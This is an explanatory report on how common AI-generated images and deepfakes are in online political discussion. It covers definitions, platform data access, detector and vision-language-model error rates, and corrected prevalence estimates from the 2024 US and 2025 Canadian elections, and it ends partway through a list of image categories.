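# AI-generated images and deepfakes in political and conspiracy communities online: how common they are and how they spread

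## What counts as an AI-generated political image, and what is being measured?

An AI-generated image, or synthetic image, is a picture that a generative model has produced, wholly or in large part. A generative model is a program that has learned from huge numbers of existing pictures and makes new ones, usually from a written instruction. Political examples range from cartoons of a president as a superhero to fabricated news photographs of events that never happened. People post them in the same feeds and forums as ordinary photographs, memes and screenshots.

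Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. The interviewees described far fewer deceptive fakes than the fact-checkers and officials had expected. Many commentators had also predicted a "deepfake deluge" that year, when countries with more than half the world's people held major elections. Other researchers have measured how common AI-generated content is on the platforms themselves. Their figures range from half a percent to more than twenty percent, and much of that range comes from differences in what they counted.

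### Four kinds of picture

In May 2023 a wholly AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, now X. No explosion had happened. The verified account of the Russian state broadcaster RT posted the image, as did an account posing as part of Bloomberg. Share prices dipped and soon recovered. According to *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, the signs that the image was generated were fence bars and windows that should have been regular but were not.

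A face swap starts from real footage and puts one person's face on another's body. The best-known political example is a spoof video of Barack Obama, though it used a closely related technique and is not strictly a face swap. Software reshaped Obama's mouth to fit an impersonator's words. Its makers meant the video as a warning about the technology.

An edited photograph keeps most of the original. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, people shared a news photograph that had been altered to make the Secret Service agents shielding him appear to smile. AI tools can now make such a change in seconds, though ordinary photo software can do it too.

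A miscaptioned image is a real picture with a false time, place or meaning attached. In 2018, critics of the Trump administration shared genuine photographs of migrant children sleeping in a wire enclosure, but the photographs were from 2014, when Obama was president. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that miscaptioned pictures outnumber edited and AI-generated ones among the posts that X users report as misleading. Miscaptioning takes no skill or software, which helps explain why it is more common.

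These categories overlap. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes images that pass through a generative model, then ordinary retouching, then a platform's compression on upload. Chrysidis and colleagues sort misleading media into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated, but a photograph altered with an AI tool could reasonably count as either of the last two. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of the rules on 40 platforms, uses "AI-generated content" for anything produced partly or wholly with AI. A count of "AI images" can therefore vary a good deal depending on the definition used.

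### Two senses of "deepfake"

The most troublesome term is "deepfake", which dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual videos made by face-swapping. Most scholars still define it with that origin in mind. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 academic papers. Of these, 95.3% covered transferring one identity onto another, and only 5.9% covered creating a person who does not exist. (A paper could fall under both.) *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this narrow sense, defining deepfakes as highly realistic media that often show people doing or saying things they never did. It distinguishes deepfakes from "cheapfakes", which need only cropping, splicing or Photoshop.

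Other researchers use "deepfake" for nearly everything a model produces. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, equate deepfakes with AI-generated media, and about half of the deepfakes they found were harmless political jokes and symbols or had nothing to do with politics. Many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits or overlays. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, also define the term broadly and include older editing techniques. In their sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, 78.3% were plainly unrealistic. The White House has since posted pictures of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman, which are not meant to be mistaken for photographs.

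The term "deepfake" is best kept for its narrow sense of AI-generated or AI-altered media that falsely depicts a real person or event. By this definition, the Jedi picture is an AI-generated image but not a deepfake, and the Canadian figures are counts of AI-generated images, despite the paper's title. The distinction matters because someone who reads that "5.9% of election images were deepfakes" will probably imagine forged evidence.

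### How the tools changed

Face swaps in 2017 required footage of a real person and some technical patience. In 2019 a website called ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com began generating a new, invented face each time a visitor refreshed the page, and operators of fake accounts used these faces as profile pictures. Visitors could not control the result, and the site's model could produce only faces. Text-to-image tools, which reached the public in 2022 with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, let users create a picture of almost anything by typing a description. They drew hands, lettering and repeated details such as fence posts badly. Chatbots at first passed picture requests to a separate image generator, as ChatGPT did with DALL-E 3, but in 2025 ChatGPT's own model, GPT-4o, began making the pictures itself. OpenAI opened this feature to free users that April, and DFRLab found that ChatGPT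 could put an organisation's correct logo and typeface into an office scene from a one-line request. Later that year, Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 made realistic short videos about as easy to produce as images. Studies of images from 2023 and 2026 therefore cover rather different material, and the signs that showed the Pentagon picture was fake are less reliable for identifying newer fakes.

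### Where the images circulate

Most of the evidence comes from X, where posts are public by default. Users can repost a post to their own followers, and a ranking algorithm also shows posts to people who follow neither the author nor the reposter. X displays a view count on each post, so researchers can measure reach (the number of views) as well as engagement (likes, reposts and replies).

Getting the data has become expensive. X used to sell access to its API, the interface through which programs fetch posts, in flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000, but it moved to pay-per-use pricing in 2026 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). The new plans have a cap of 3 million posts a month. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24.7 million posts about the 2024 US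 election, which would take more than eight months to collect under that cap. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access that EU law requires.

Official data access, where it exists, can also be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran dummy accounts on Instagram and TikTok during election periods and recorded every post the accounts were shown. When they looked for those posts through the platforms' research interfaces, up to about half were missing.

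Reddit consists of subreddits, topic forums with their own rules and volunteer moderators, where votes move posts up or down. An image spreads when someone crossposts it to another subreddit or uploads it again. Chains of these copies form a cascade, the tree of who copied from whom. Reddit tightened its data access in 2023, and almost 7,000 subreddits went private in protest on June 12 that year, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025). Volunteer archives such as Arctic Shift still let researchers download whole forums, with votes and comments but no usable view counts.

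Bluesky resembles X in layout, with followers and reposts, but its data is much easier to get because anyone can read its public posts through a free interface. It is smaller than X and leans left, and few people have studied it. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) surveys the papers at one large conference on social media research and finds that X and Reddit each appear in about 16% of the 2026 contributions, while three papers mention Bluesky.

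Truth Social, which Trump founded in October 2021, copies the old Twitter design and calls its reposts "ReTruths". Researchers collect posts with Truthbrush, an unofficial tool. Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues (2026), in *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates*, compared posts there with three conservative subreddits over eight months of 2022. Their main Truth Social collection held 476,119 usable posts from 2,695 users, about 177 each. On r/Conservative, a similar number of posts came from 65,917 users, fewer than 8 each. Some of that gap reflects how the researchers drew the samples, but it is still a reason not to treat a share of posts as a share of people.

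On 4chan's politics board, /pol/, people post anonymously and threads vanish within days. The board has no followers or repost button, so an image spreads only when someone saves it and posts it again. Outside researchers can collect threads before they vanish, but they can't calculate what share of users posted a given kind of image because there are no user accounts to count. On a Telegram channel, one administrator broadcasts to subscribers, who can forward messages elsewhere. Anyone can collect messages from public channels, which show a view count on each message, but private channels require an invitation. Samples of Telegram therefore include only channels that researchers knew to look for.

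### Community Notes

Several of the largest datasets come from Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections to one another's posts. It began as a pilot in January 2021. A volunteer contributor writes a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other contributors rate it. An algorithm publishes the note only if raters who usually disagree, judging by their past ratings, agree that it is helpful. Until then, the note has the status "Needs More Ratings" and the public does not see it. A published note can lose that status if later ratings go against it. X removes the post itself only if it breaks the platform's other rules.

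Research that Chrysidis and colleagues cite found that only about 11.5% of Community Notes on X are published, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful broadly fell from May 2024. Since 2023, experienced contributors have been able to mark a note as being about an image, and X then attaches it to other posts that contain the same image. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* reported at the launch that the matching erred on the side of caution, so some copies do not get the note.

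Researchers like X's Community Notes because anyone can download the notes and their ratings. However, they record only what contributors noticed, cared about and agreed on. Since September 2025, X has also allowed outside programs to write notes, though human contributors still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the system at X's parent company, reports that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. A rise in flagged AI-generated images after September 2025 could therefore mean more such images, or just more notes.

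### Four percentages from one forum

In a hypothetical political forum, 200 accounts post 1,000 images in a month. Of these, 80 are AI-generated and come from 30 accounts. Users flag 50 images as misleading, 10 of which are AI-generated. The 1,000 images draw 500,000 views in total, including 5,000 for the AI-generated ones.

| What is counted | AI-generated | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images posted | 80 | 1,000 | 8% |
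| Accounts that posted at least one | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| Images flagged as misleading | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Views | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1% |

All four shares are correct. A headline writer could choose "one in five" or "one in a hundred" without telling a lie.

Researchers usually use "prevalence" to mean the share of images posted. During the week of Canada's April 2025 election, Livernoche and colleagues flagged 7.9% of the image posts they had collected on X. Six months later, those flagged posts accounted for 0.5% of views. The gap between share of posts and share of views was wider than in the invented forum.

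The share of accounts that post AI-generated images tends to be higher than the share of images that are AI-generated, because an account counts if it posts even one. Chen and colleagues judged 12.33% of the election images posted on X from July to September 2024 to be AI-generated, but 88,045 of the 414,541 accounts that posted images, or 21%, had shared at least one. The share of accounts rises the longer a study runs, even if nobody changes their habits. It is also unusually sensitive to mistakes by the detector, the program that labels images as AI-generated or not, because an account that has posted hundreds of real photographs will be counted if just one of them is mislabeled.

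The AI-generated share of flagged misinformation has a different denominator. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 posts that carried a published Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025 and found AI-generated content in 7.33%. The similarity to the Canadian 7.9% is a coincidence, since these posts had all been judged misleading already and the study counted text, audio and video as well as images. The figure also doesn't measure how many AI-generated images mislead anyone. In the invented forum, 70 of the 80 drew no flag, perhaps because they were obvious jokes or because nobody noticed.

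Of the four measures, the share of views is the closest to what people encounter, but it is also the least stable. If one of the forum's 80 AI-generated images had drawn another 95,000 views, that share would have risen from 1% to 17% while the other three stayed the same. Copies also complicate the image count. If 40 of the 80 were uploads of one picture, the forum would hold only 41 different AI-generated images among 961 different images, and their share would fall from 8% to 4%.

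## How do researchers find these images, and how wrong can the counts be?

Researchers have to identify AI-generated images before they can count them, and every method makes mistakes. A method can miss AI-generated images, which lowers the count, or flag real ones, which raises it. Real images are the large majority in political feeds, so even a low error rate on them can produce more false flags than there are AI-generated images.

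### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a neural network that developers have adjusted, using many pictures labeled "real" or "generated", until it separates the two. It relies largely on pixel patterns that people can't see. It gives each new picture a score, and researchers count every picture above a cutoff, often 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, as AI-generated.

A detector's training pictures matter at least as much as the design of its network. Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFake*, built a training set with political images in mind. They started from LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web pictures, and kept three million that showed faces or newsworthy events. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, wrote a detailed description of each. The team gave some of these descriptions to image generators, including Midjourney, Imagen and GPT Image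 1, and got 963,000 synthetic images of similar scenes. Because the real and synthetic pictures share their subjects, a detector can't do well just by learning which subjects, such as dragons, are more common in generated pictures.

The team then trained the same type of network separately on OpenFake and on two older collections, GenImage and Semi-Truths. They tested each version on 1,220 images from social media posts around the 2025 Canadian election. The OpenFake version caught 86.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the real images. The GenImage version caught 4.3% of the fakes. The Semi-Truths version caught 90.8%, but it also flagged 78% of the real images. In a feed where 7% of images are AI-generated, the three versions would flag about 8%, 0.5% and 79% of all images, respectively.

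Detectors do worst on the images that people most want to catch. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, most of which had circulated as photographic evidence for some claim, and 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. On average, the ten trained detectors tested caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One detector that had averaged 95% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on fakes and on real images) across eight earlier tests scored 61% on this one. Small edits are especially hard to detect. In one case, somebody erased two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a fire hazard had been cleared, leaving nearly all of the picture genuine.

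Some of this loss in accuracy is avoidable. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and Karageorgiou (2025) also found that detectors with excellent benchmark scores performed poorly on social media images, but they substantially improved several detectors by changing how they process images.

### Asking a vision-language model

The simplest method is to ask the model behind a chatbot whether a picture is AI-generated. In their study of the 2024 US election on X, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o this about each image and told it to answer in one word. The method needs no training data and scales to millions of images.

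Of about 2.46 million images, 90.5% got a usable answer. The rest failed to download or were refused, probably for sensitive content. The study's estimate that 12.33% were AI-generated covers only the images with an answer. If none of the others were AI-generated, the share of all images would be 11.2%, and if all of them were, it would be 20.7%. Neither extreme is likely, but refusals in a political dataset probably aren't random.

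Vision-language models make different mistakes from trained detectors because they can use the meaning of a scene. Yu and colleagues showed several of them a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi labelled it fake, partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 labelled it real because the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire. Chrysidis and colleagues found that three vision-language models caught a fake picture of the pope with a rainbow flag that three trained detectors had missed. The same models missed a fake of Joe Biden that the detectors caught, perhaps because nothing in the scene was implausible. Counts made with vision-language models will therefore over-represent strange scenes and well-known fakes, some of which may have been in the models' training data.

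The text around a picture also affects whether a model identifies it as fake. Yu and colleagues had two versions of 126 fakes, one with the surrounding post or collage and one cropped to the picture itself. GPT-5.6 caught 62% of the uncropped versions and 34% of the cropped ones. A researcher who gives it screenshots of posts is therefore partly measuring whether a caption or watermark reveals that the picture is fake.

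Even so, the general models did better than the trained detectors in that test. The eight general models caught 52% of the fakes on average (using the cropped versions) and wrongly flagged under 6% of the photographs. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

### Community Notes and fact-checkers' archives

Other researchers rely on X's users to detect the images. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024), an early study of this kind, used Community Notes to find 556 posts with synthetic images or videos between December 2022 and September 2023. Those posts had more than 1.5 billion views, or at least 2.7 million each on average. Users evidently add notes mostly to posts that many people have already seen, so AI-generated pictures with few views will hardly ever get one.

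Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 3, decide from the text alone whether each of 94,343 published notes referred to AI-generated content. This method relies on the knowledge of the notes' contributors, who may have traced the original photograph, but it misses AI-generated images when the notes debunk them without mentioning AI. Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 40% of notes on AI-generated images do not explicitly mention AI. Their method combines a keyword search of the note with Gemma 3's reading of the note, the post and the image, and settles disagreements by majority vote.

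Both teams checked their labels by hand. Chrysidis and colleagues agreed with 91% of the AI-generated image labels in a sample. Drolsbach and colleagues showed three coders 100 pairs of posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to be AI-generated. The coders largely agreed with the model, but picking the likelier of two posts is easier than judging one alone. The comparison also can't measure how many AI-generated posts the method missed across the whole dataset.

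The two datasets also differ in which notes they include. Drolsbach and colleagues used only published notes, while Chrysidis and colleagues also included notes that never got enough support to be published, so one contributor's suspicion is enough for a post to be counted. They also dropped posts that X or the author had since removed. Contributors increasingly cite answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence, so some of these human labels depend on a vision-language model.

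Fact-checkers' archives have stronger evidence for each image but a narrower selection. The Political Deepfakes Incident Database gathers political fakes from social media, along with some real images that people alleged to be fake. Lin and colleagues drew 232 images from it, all with outside verification. Most came from X, most dated from 2023 and 2024, and they largely concerned US politics and prominent politicians. Yu and colleagues say their own collection favours traceable cases, since it includes an image only if somebody has documented how it was made.

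An archive like this cannot show how common fakes are, because nobody recorded how many ordinary images the collectors passed over. It is also awkward for testing detectors, because about 86% of the images that Lin and colleagues used were fake. A program that labelled every image fake would have scored about 86%, and only four of the nine commercial tools did better. The most accurate, Reality Defender, scored 93.5%. Its results imply that it labelled four of the 32 real images as fake, or one in eight, but 32 images are too few to give a reliable rate.

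### Hand coding

People are bad at spotting AI-generated images when they have only the picture and a few seconds. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on difficult photographs and Midjourney images, mostly portraits. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the *OpenFake* team's survey of 100 people, participants identified 88% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, as AI-generated, but only 49% of those from Google's Imagen 3. They also mistook 28% of the real photographs for fakes.

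Besides looking at the image itself, careful coders run reverse image searches, read the accompanying text, and look for a photographer's credit or other pictures of the same event. *OpenFake* used this method on a little over 2,000 randomly chosen images posted to X, Reddit and Bluesky during a 72-hour period around the Canadian election, and found 163 deepfakes (about 8%), using a broad definition of the term. This estimate is valuable because no detector was involved.

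The count is least reliable for images that nobody could identify as real or fake. The team kept 1,057 images as real and discarded about 800 others, either because they were irrelevant to a test of photographs (screenshots of text, drawings) or because there was no evidence either way. The 163 fakes make up 13% of the images the team kept, but some convincing fakes may well be among those it discarded.

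### Platform labels

Platforms could make this work unnecessary by labeling AI-generated images. Many image generators attach a machine-readable tag to their output, and several platforms have promised to read these tags and show a label. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 (33%). Indicator's second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the images, while Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 (14%).

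One cause is that platforms don't all read the same tags. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, which maintains a common standard for photo metadata, notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube did label everything from OpenAI's tools. The number of labelled images therefore depends partly on which generators people used. Tags also get lost during upload. When The Washington Post posted a tagged video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, none preserved the tag, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was AI-generated.

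Labels also change with company policy. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram made creators more responsible for labeling in December 2026. If labels become more common there in 2027, that alone won't show that AI-generated images have become more common.

False alarms seem less of a problem with tags than with guesses from pixels, but they still occur. In October 2026, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's AI detector had marked five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool.

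### The CONVEX test

The most informative test for political images on X comes from Chrysidis and colleagues, using their Community Notes dataset, CONVEX. They took all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that their method had labeled AI-generated and matched them, year by year, with an equal number of miscaptioned images, which they treated as real. They then ran three trained detectors (SPAI, RINE and BFree) and three vision-language models on the roughly 21,700 images, without further training.

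The first three columns of figures below show their results. The last column is calculated from those results for a feed in which 5% of images are AI-generated instead of half.

| Tool | AI-generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct in the test | Flags that would be correct at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41% | 25% | 63% | 8% |
| RINE | 53% | 31% | 64% | 8% |
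| BFree | 53% | 28% | 66% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 31% | 70% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52% | 21% | 71% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% | 79% | 16% |

GPT-5-mini had the best overall accuracy at 69.9%, just ahead of Gemma 3 at 69.6%. Gemma 3 caught more fakes but also flagged twice as many real images. The last column matters most for counting. In a feed of 1,000 images with 50 AI-generated ones, GPT-5-mini would catch about 28 of the 50 and wrongly flag 143 of the 950 real images. Counting every flagged image as AI-generated would give a share of 17% instead of 5%.

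All the tools also got worse over time at catching fakes. RINE caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. BFree fell from 71% to 42%, and Gemma 3 from 82% to 62%. False positive rates stayed fairly steady. Newer generators leave fewer of the traces that these tools depend on. This is a serious problem for anyone studying a trend with a fixed detector, because the number of AI-generated images could have nearly doubled between those two periods without RINE catching any more of them.

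The error rates are probably somewhat too high, because some of the labels are wrong. In a hand check, the team agreed with 92% of the miscaptioned labels, so up to 8% of the "real" half might not belong there. Even if all of that 8% were AI-generated, and the 9% of AI-generated labels that failed the check belonged to real pictures, GPT-5-mini's false positive rate would still be about 11%.

### Correcting a count

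If researchers know a detector's two error rates, they can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests. Flags come from two places: AI-generated images that the detector caught, and other images that it flagged by mistake. With every quantity written as a fraction,

flagged share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

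Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the Canadian election study, Livernoche and colleagues trained a new detector on more than five million images, mainly from OpenFake, and tested it on the 1,220 hand-checked images described above. It caught 77.9% of the fakes and was right about 99.2% of the real images, a false positive rate of 0.8%. It flagged 5.9% of the election images across X, Bluesky and Reddit. The corrected share is

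(0.059 − 0.008) / (0.779 − 0.008) = 0.051 / 0.771 ≈ 0.066, or 6.6%

At these rates, about 66 of every 1,000 images would be AI-generated. The detector would catch 51 of them and wrongly flag 7 or 8 others, which adds up to the observed 59. The team called its figure conservative, and at these rates it is slightly low, though about one flag in eight would be a mistake.

The correction is only as accurate as the rates it uses. The 0.8% error rate comes from eight mistakes among 1,057 real images, and the test left out most screenshots and drawings. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of everything in the feed, the true share would be 3.9%. The logo edits and overlays among the flagged images make a somewhat higher error rate plausible. The hand count, however, found about 8%. A true share between 4% and 8% is consistent with all of these results.

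The US study is harder to correct. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,200 AI-generated and 1,200 other images and reported a single score, an F1 of 0.96, without the two error rates. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct. On a balanced test, a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 4% would produce exactly this score. With those assumed rates, and 12.3% of images flagged, the calculation is

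(0.123 − 0.04) / (0.96 − 0.04) = 0.083 / 0.92 ≈ 0.09, or 9%

Other combinations of detection and false-alarm rates give the same F1. If GPT-4o made no false alarms and caught 92.3% of the fakes, the true share would be 13.4%. If it caught every fake and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the other images, the true share would be 4.4%. The published validation score is compatible with any share in that range, even if the election images were no harder to classify than the test images.

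The images in the CONVEX test were probably harder to classify than those in the US study. GPT-5-mini had a false positive rate of 15% in that test. At that rate, 15% of the images in a feed with no AI-generated images would be flagged, which is more than the 12.3% found in the US study, so the formula would give a negative share. This is only an illustration, because the US study used a different model, GPT-4o, on different images. The low count shows that GPT-4o's false positive rate on those images must have been below 15%. But it could have been 8% or 10%, and then most of the flagged images would be real.

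### What the validation images leave out

The US test set makes it too easy for a detector to score well. Of the 1,200 AI-generated images, 400 were invented faces that Twitter accounts had used as profile pictures, 400 came from a subreddit for pictures made with DALL-E, and 400 came from Midjourney's showcase of its users' work. The other 1,200 were random web pictures from LAION-400M, most of them from before 2022. A detector could separate many of the AI-generated images from the others by genre, because people post striking images to showcase pages and web pages are full of plain photographs.

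Political posts on X are harder to separate because they include memes with text, campaign posters, cartoons, heavily filtered portraits and screenshots of other posts. A glossy poster by a human designer may look more like Midjourney's showcase images than like a web photograph, while a dull AI-generated street scene may look more like a web photograph. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism of other collections that draw on creators' own communities. Their alternative also has a gap, because its real images are photographs with a known source. Gemini-3.8-Flash's 1.6% false positive rate on those photographs is weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag a human-made meme as AI-generated.

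Detectors can also be unreliable on screenshots. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detection methods on 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images full of text, such as social media screenshots, news pages and photographed documents. Several well-known detectors that had averaged 86.7% accuracy on GenImage's natural scenes averaged 51.8% on these images, hardly better than guessing. Most tools erred mainly by missing fakes. GPT-5.4, for example, wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the real images but caught only 38% of the generated ones. In examples from *SynCred-Bench* (2026), models judged AI-made screenshots of a news site and a film page to be real, with high confidence, because the layout was consistent and the text was crisp.

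A few of the trained detectors in *TextFake* did raise many false alarms, and one, AIDE, flagged 42% of the real images. It is therefore hard to predict whether a feed full of screenshots will push a count up or down, because that depends on the tool. The best check is to hand-label a random sample from the same feed, keep the awkward images in it, and publish both error rates. The Canadian study comes closest, since it used test images from its own election data and reported both rates, but it left out the awkward images.

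### Posts, copies and originals

Even with a perfect detector, the counts would depend on which posts researchers check. The Canadian study excluded retweets, so it measured what people posted themselves. It also excluded accounts on X with fewer than 100 followers, to limit spam. This cutoff may have lowered the share of AI-generated images it found, because AI-generated misinformation tended to come from smaller accounts in the posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied.

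Suppose people make 100 original image posts, 10 of them with AI-generated images, for a share of 10%. If others repost each AI-generated image twice and each of the rest five times, AI-generated images make up 30 of the 570 appearances, or 5.3%. If the reposting rates are swapped, the share is 18%, even though the original posts are the same. Counting only originals suits questions about how many people use the tools, while including reposts comes closer to what followers see.

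CONVEX instead counts each pairing of a note with a post, so a post with three notes is counted three times. Images on X average nearly two notes per post. Contested posts therefore count more than posts with a single uncontroversial correction.

Counting unique images requires software that recognises copies after cropping, recompression or the addition of a caption. If the software misses a copy, the same picture is counted twice, and the detector may label the two versions differently. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression could change detectors' results drastically. If researchers don't remove copies, one error can be repeated many times. In a set of 2.5 million images, about the size of the US study, a single real photograph uploaded 25,000 times would add one percentage point to the AI-generated share if the detector mislabelled it as AI-generated each time.

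## What share of the images in political discussion is AI-generated?

Most published figures for the AI-generated share of political images and posts fall between about 1% and 12%. They cover election campaigns in North America and Europe and are based almost entirely on public posts from a few large platforms.

### The 2024 US election

The largest count, by Chen and colleagues, covers posts on X from July 1 to September 30, 2024. They used all the posts from that period in an existing collection, which was gathered by matching keywords about the campaign's candidates, events and issues. The posts came from 3.1 million accounts and contained about 2.5 million images. Of the images GPT-4o could judge, it flagged 12.33% as AI-generated. A separate program flagged only 1.37% of the posts' texts as AI-written. The conference version, *Synthetic politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), also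 reports that about 12% of the images were AI-generated.

The daily share averaged 12.25%, with spikes and dips. The data stop five weeks before election day. The paper also reports that 23% of the 379,025 accounts that shared an image had shared at least one flagged image. Its table of basic statistics lists 414,541 image-sharing accounts, which would make the share 21%. The smaller total may leave out accounts whose images got no usable answer.

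*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a hand check of 2,000 images by Chen and colleagues, and gives the false positive rate as 6.5%. That rate is ambiguous, which makes the 12% harder to interpret. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 6.5% of ordinary images, the true share of AI-generated images was only about 6%. If instead 6.5% of its flags were wrong, the true share stays near 12%.

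The share was lower on Instagram during some of the same months. For *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues used Meta's CrowdTangle tool to collect 239,526 images from posts with election keywords between April 5 and August 9, 2024. An OpenAI detector flagged 5.2% of the images as AI-generated. It flagged 8.4% of those from 139 accounts chosen for having the most posts, the most likes or the most likes per post.

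Memes made up about 10% of the Instagram posts, and 15.3% of the memes were AI-generated, which puts the share among all other images at about 4%. A search that returns more memes will tend to find a higher share of AI-generated images, even on the same platform in the same week.

The Instagram figure is also rather uncertain. Two research assistants coded 500 images by hand and found the automated labels 85% to 92% accurate. Even at 92% accuracy, 8% of the labels would be wrong, which is more than the 5.2% of images flagged as AI-generated. If OpenAI's detector recognises OpenAI's own images better than Midjourney's, it will also have missed many AI-generated images.

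Gueorguieva and colleagues studied what politicians' own campaigns published. Their dataset covers 12,977 candidates, from mayors to US senators, in elections from 2023 to 2025. For each candidate with an account on X, they collected posts from about five months before the election to one month after. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-generated. Nearly all of these came from X. Campaign websites had a higher share, 10.5%, but contributed only 464 images.

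The candidates' 6.1% is half of what Chen and colleagues found among X users in general. A small test suggests that the gap isn't explained by the two teams' use of different models. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from the earlier study, half of which that study had labeled AI-generated. It flagged about 67% of the images with that label and about 10% of the others. At those rates, it would have flagged roughly 17% of all the images in the earlier study, nearly three times the share it flagged among candidates' images. Candidates therefore probably posted a smaller share of AI-generated images than other users. Part of the difference could still come from the type of picture, if campaigns post more plain photographs and the model rarely mistakes those for AI.

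The same team found that candidates' use of AI rose from 2024 to 2025 in US House and state legislative races. But their measure combines text and images in one score, so the rise could have come from text alone.

### The 2025 Canadian election

Livernoche and colleagues collected 187,778 image posts from April 24 to 29, 2025, around the vote on April 28. On X, they searched for politicians' names and general terms such as "#cdnpoli". They ran similar searches on Bluesky and collected Reddit posts from selected subreddits. They report excluding reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers only for X.

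Their detector flagged 11,005 posts, or 5.9%:

| Platform | Image posts | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 9,516 | 7.9% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 1,441 | 2.2% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 48 | 3.3% |

The overall figure of 5.9% mostly reflects X, which supplied nearly two thirds of the posts and 86% of the flagged ones. If the collection had included more Bluesky posts, the overall figure would have been lower, even with the same rate on each platform.

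The gap between X and Bluesky is probably real, because the posts come from the same week, the searches were similar, and the same detector checked them all. Correcting for the detector's measured error rates widens the gap, putting the shares at about 9% on X and just under 2% on Bluesky. The left-leaning user base on Bluesky doesn't fully explain the gap, since among accounts the researchers classed as left-leaning, the detector flagged about 6% of image posts on X and 2% on Bluesky.

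The Reddit figure is much less reliable. It rests on only 48 flagged posts, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 2.5% to 4.4%. At the detector's measured false positive rate, 11 or 12 of those posts would have been flagged by mistake. The researchers also chose which subreddits to include, and a different list could have given a different share.

Deletions would not have changed the share found on X much, because flagged posts disappeared at about the same rate as the others. By that autumn, six months later, 13.8% of the flagged posts and 13.0% of the others were gone.

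Livernoche and colleagues also sorted the flagged posts by purpose. They gave each image and its accompanying text to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, which chose one of seven categories:

- **Defamatory:** mocks or attacks a person or group.
- **Conspiratorial:** suggests hidden control or corruption.
- **Propaganda:** promotes a leader, party or ideology.
- **Fabricated:** imitates a realistic photograph or news image.
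- **Hate:** targets an identity group.
- **Benign:** makes a political point through satire, symbols or metaphor.
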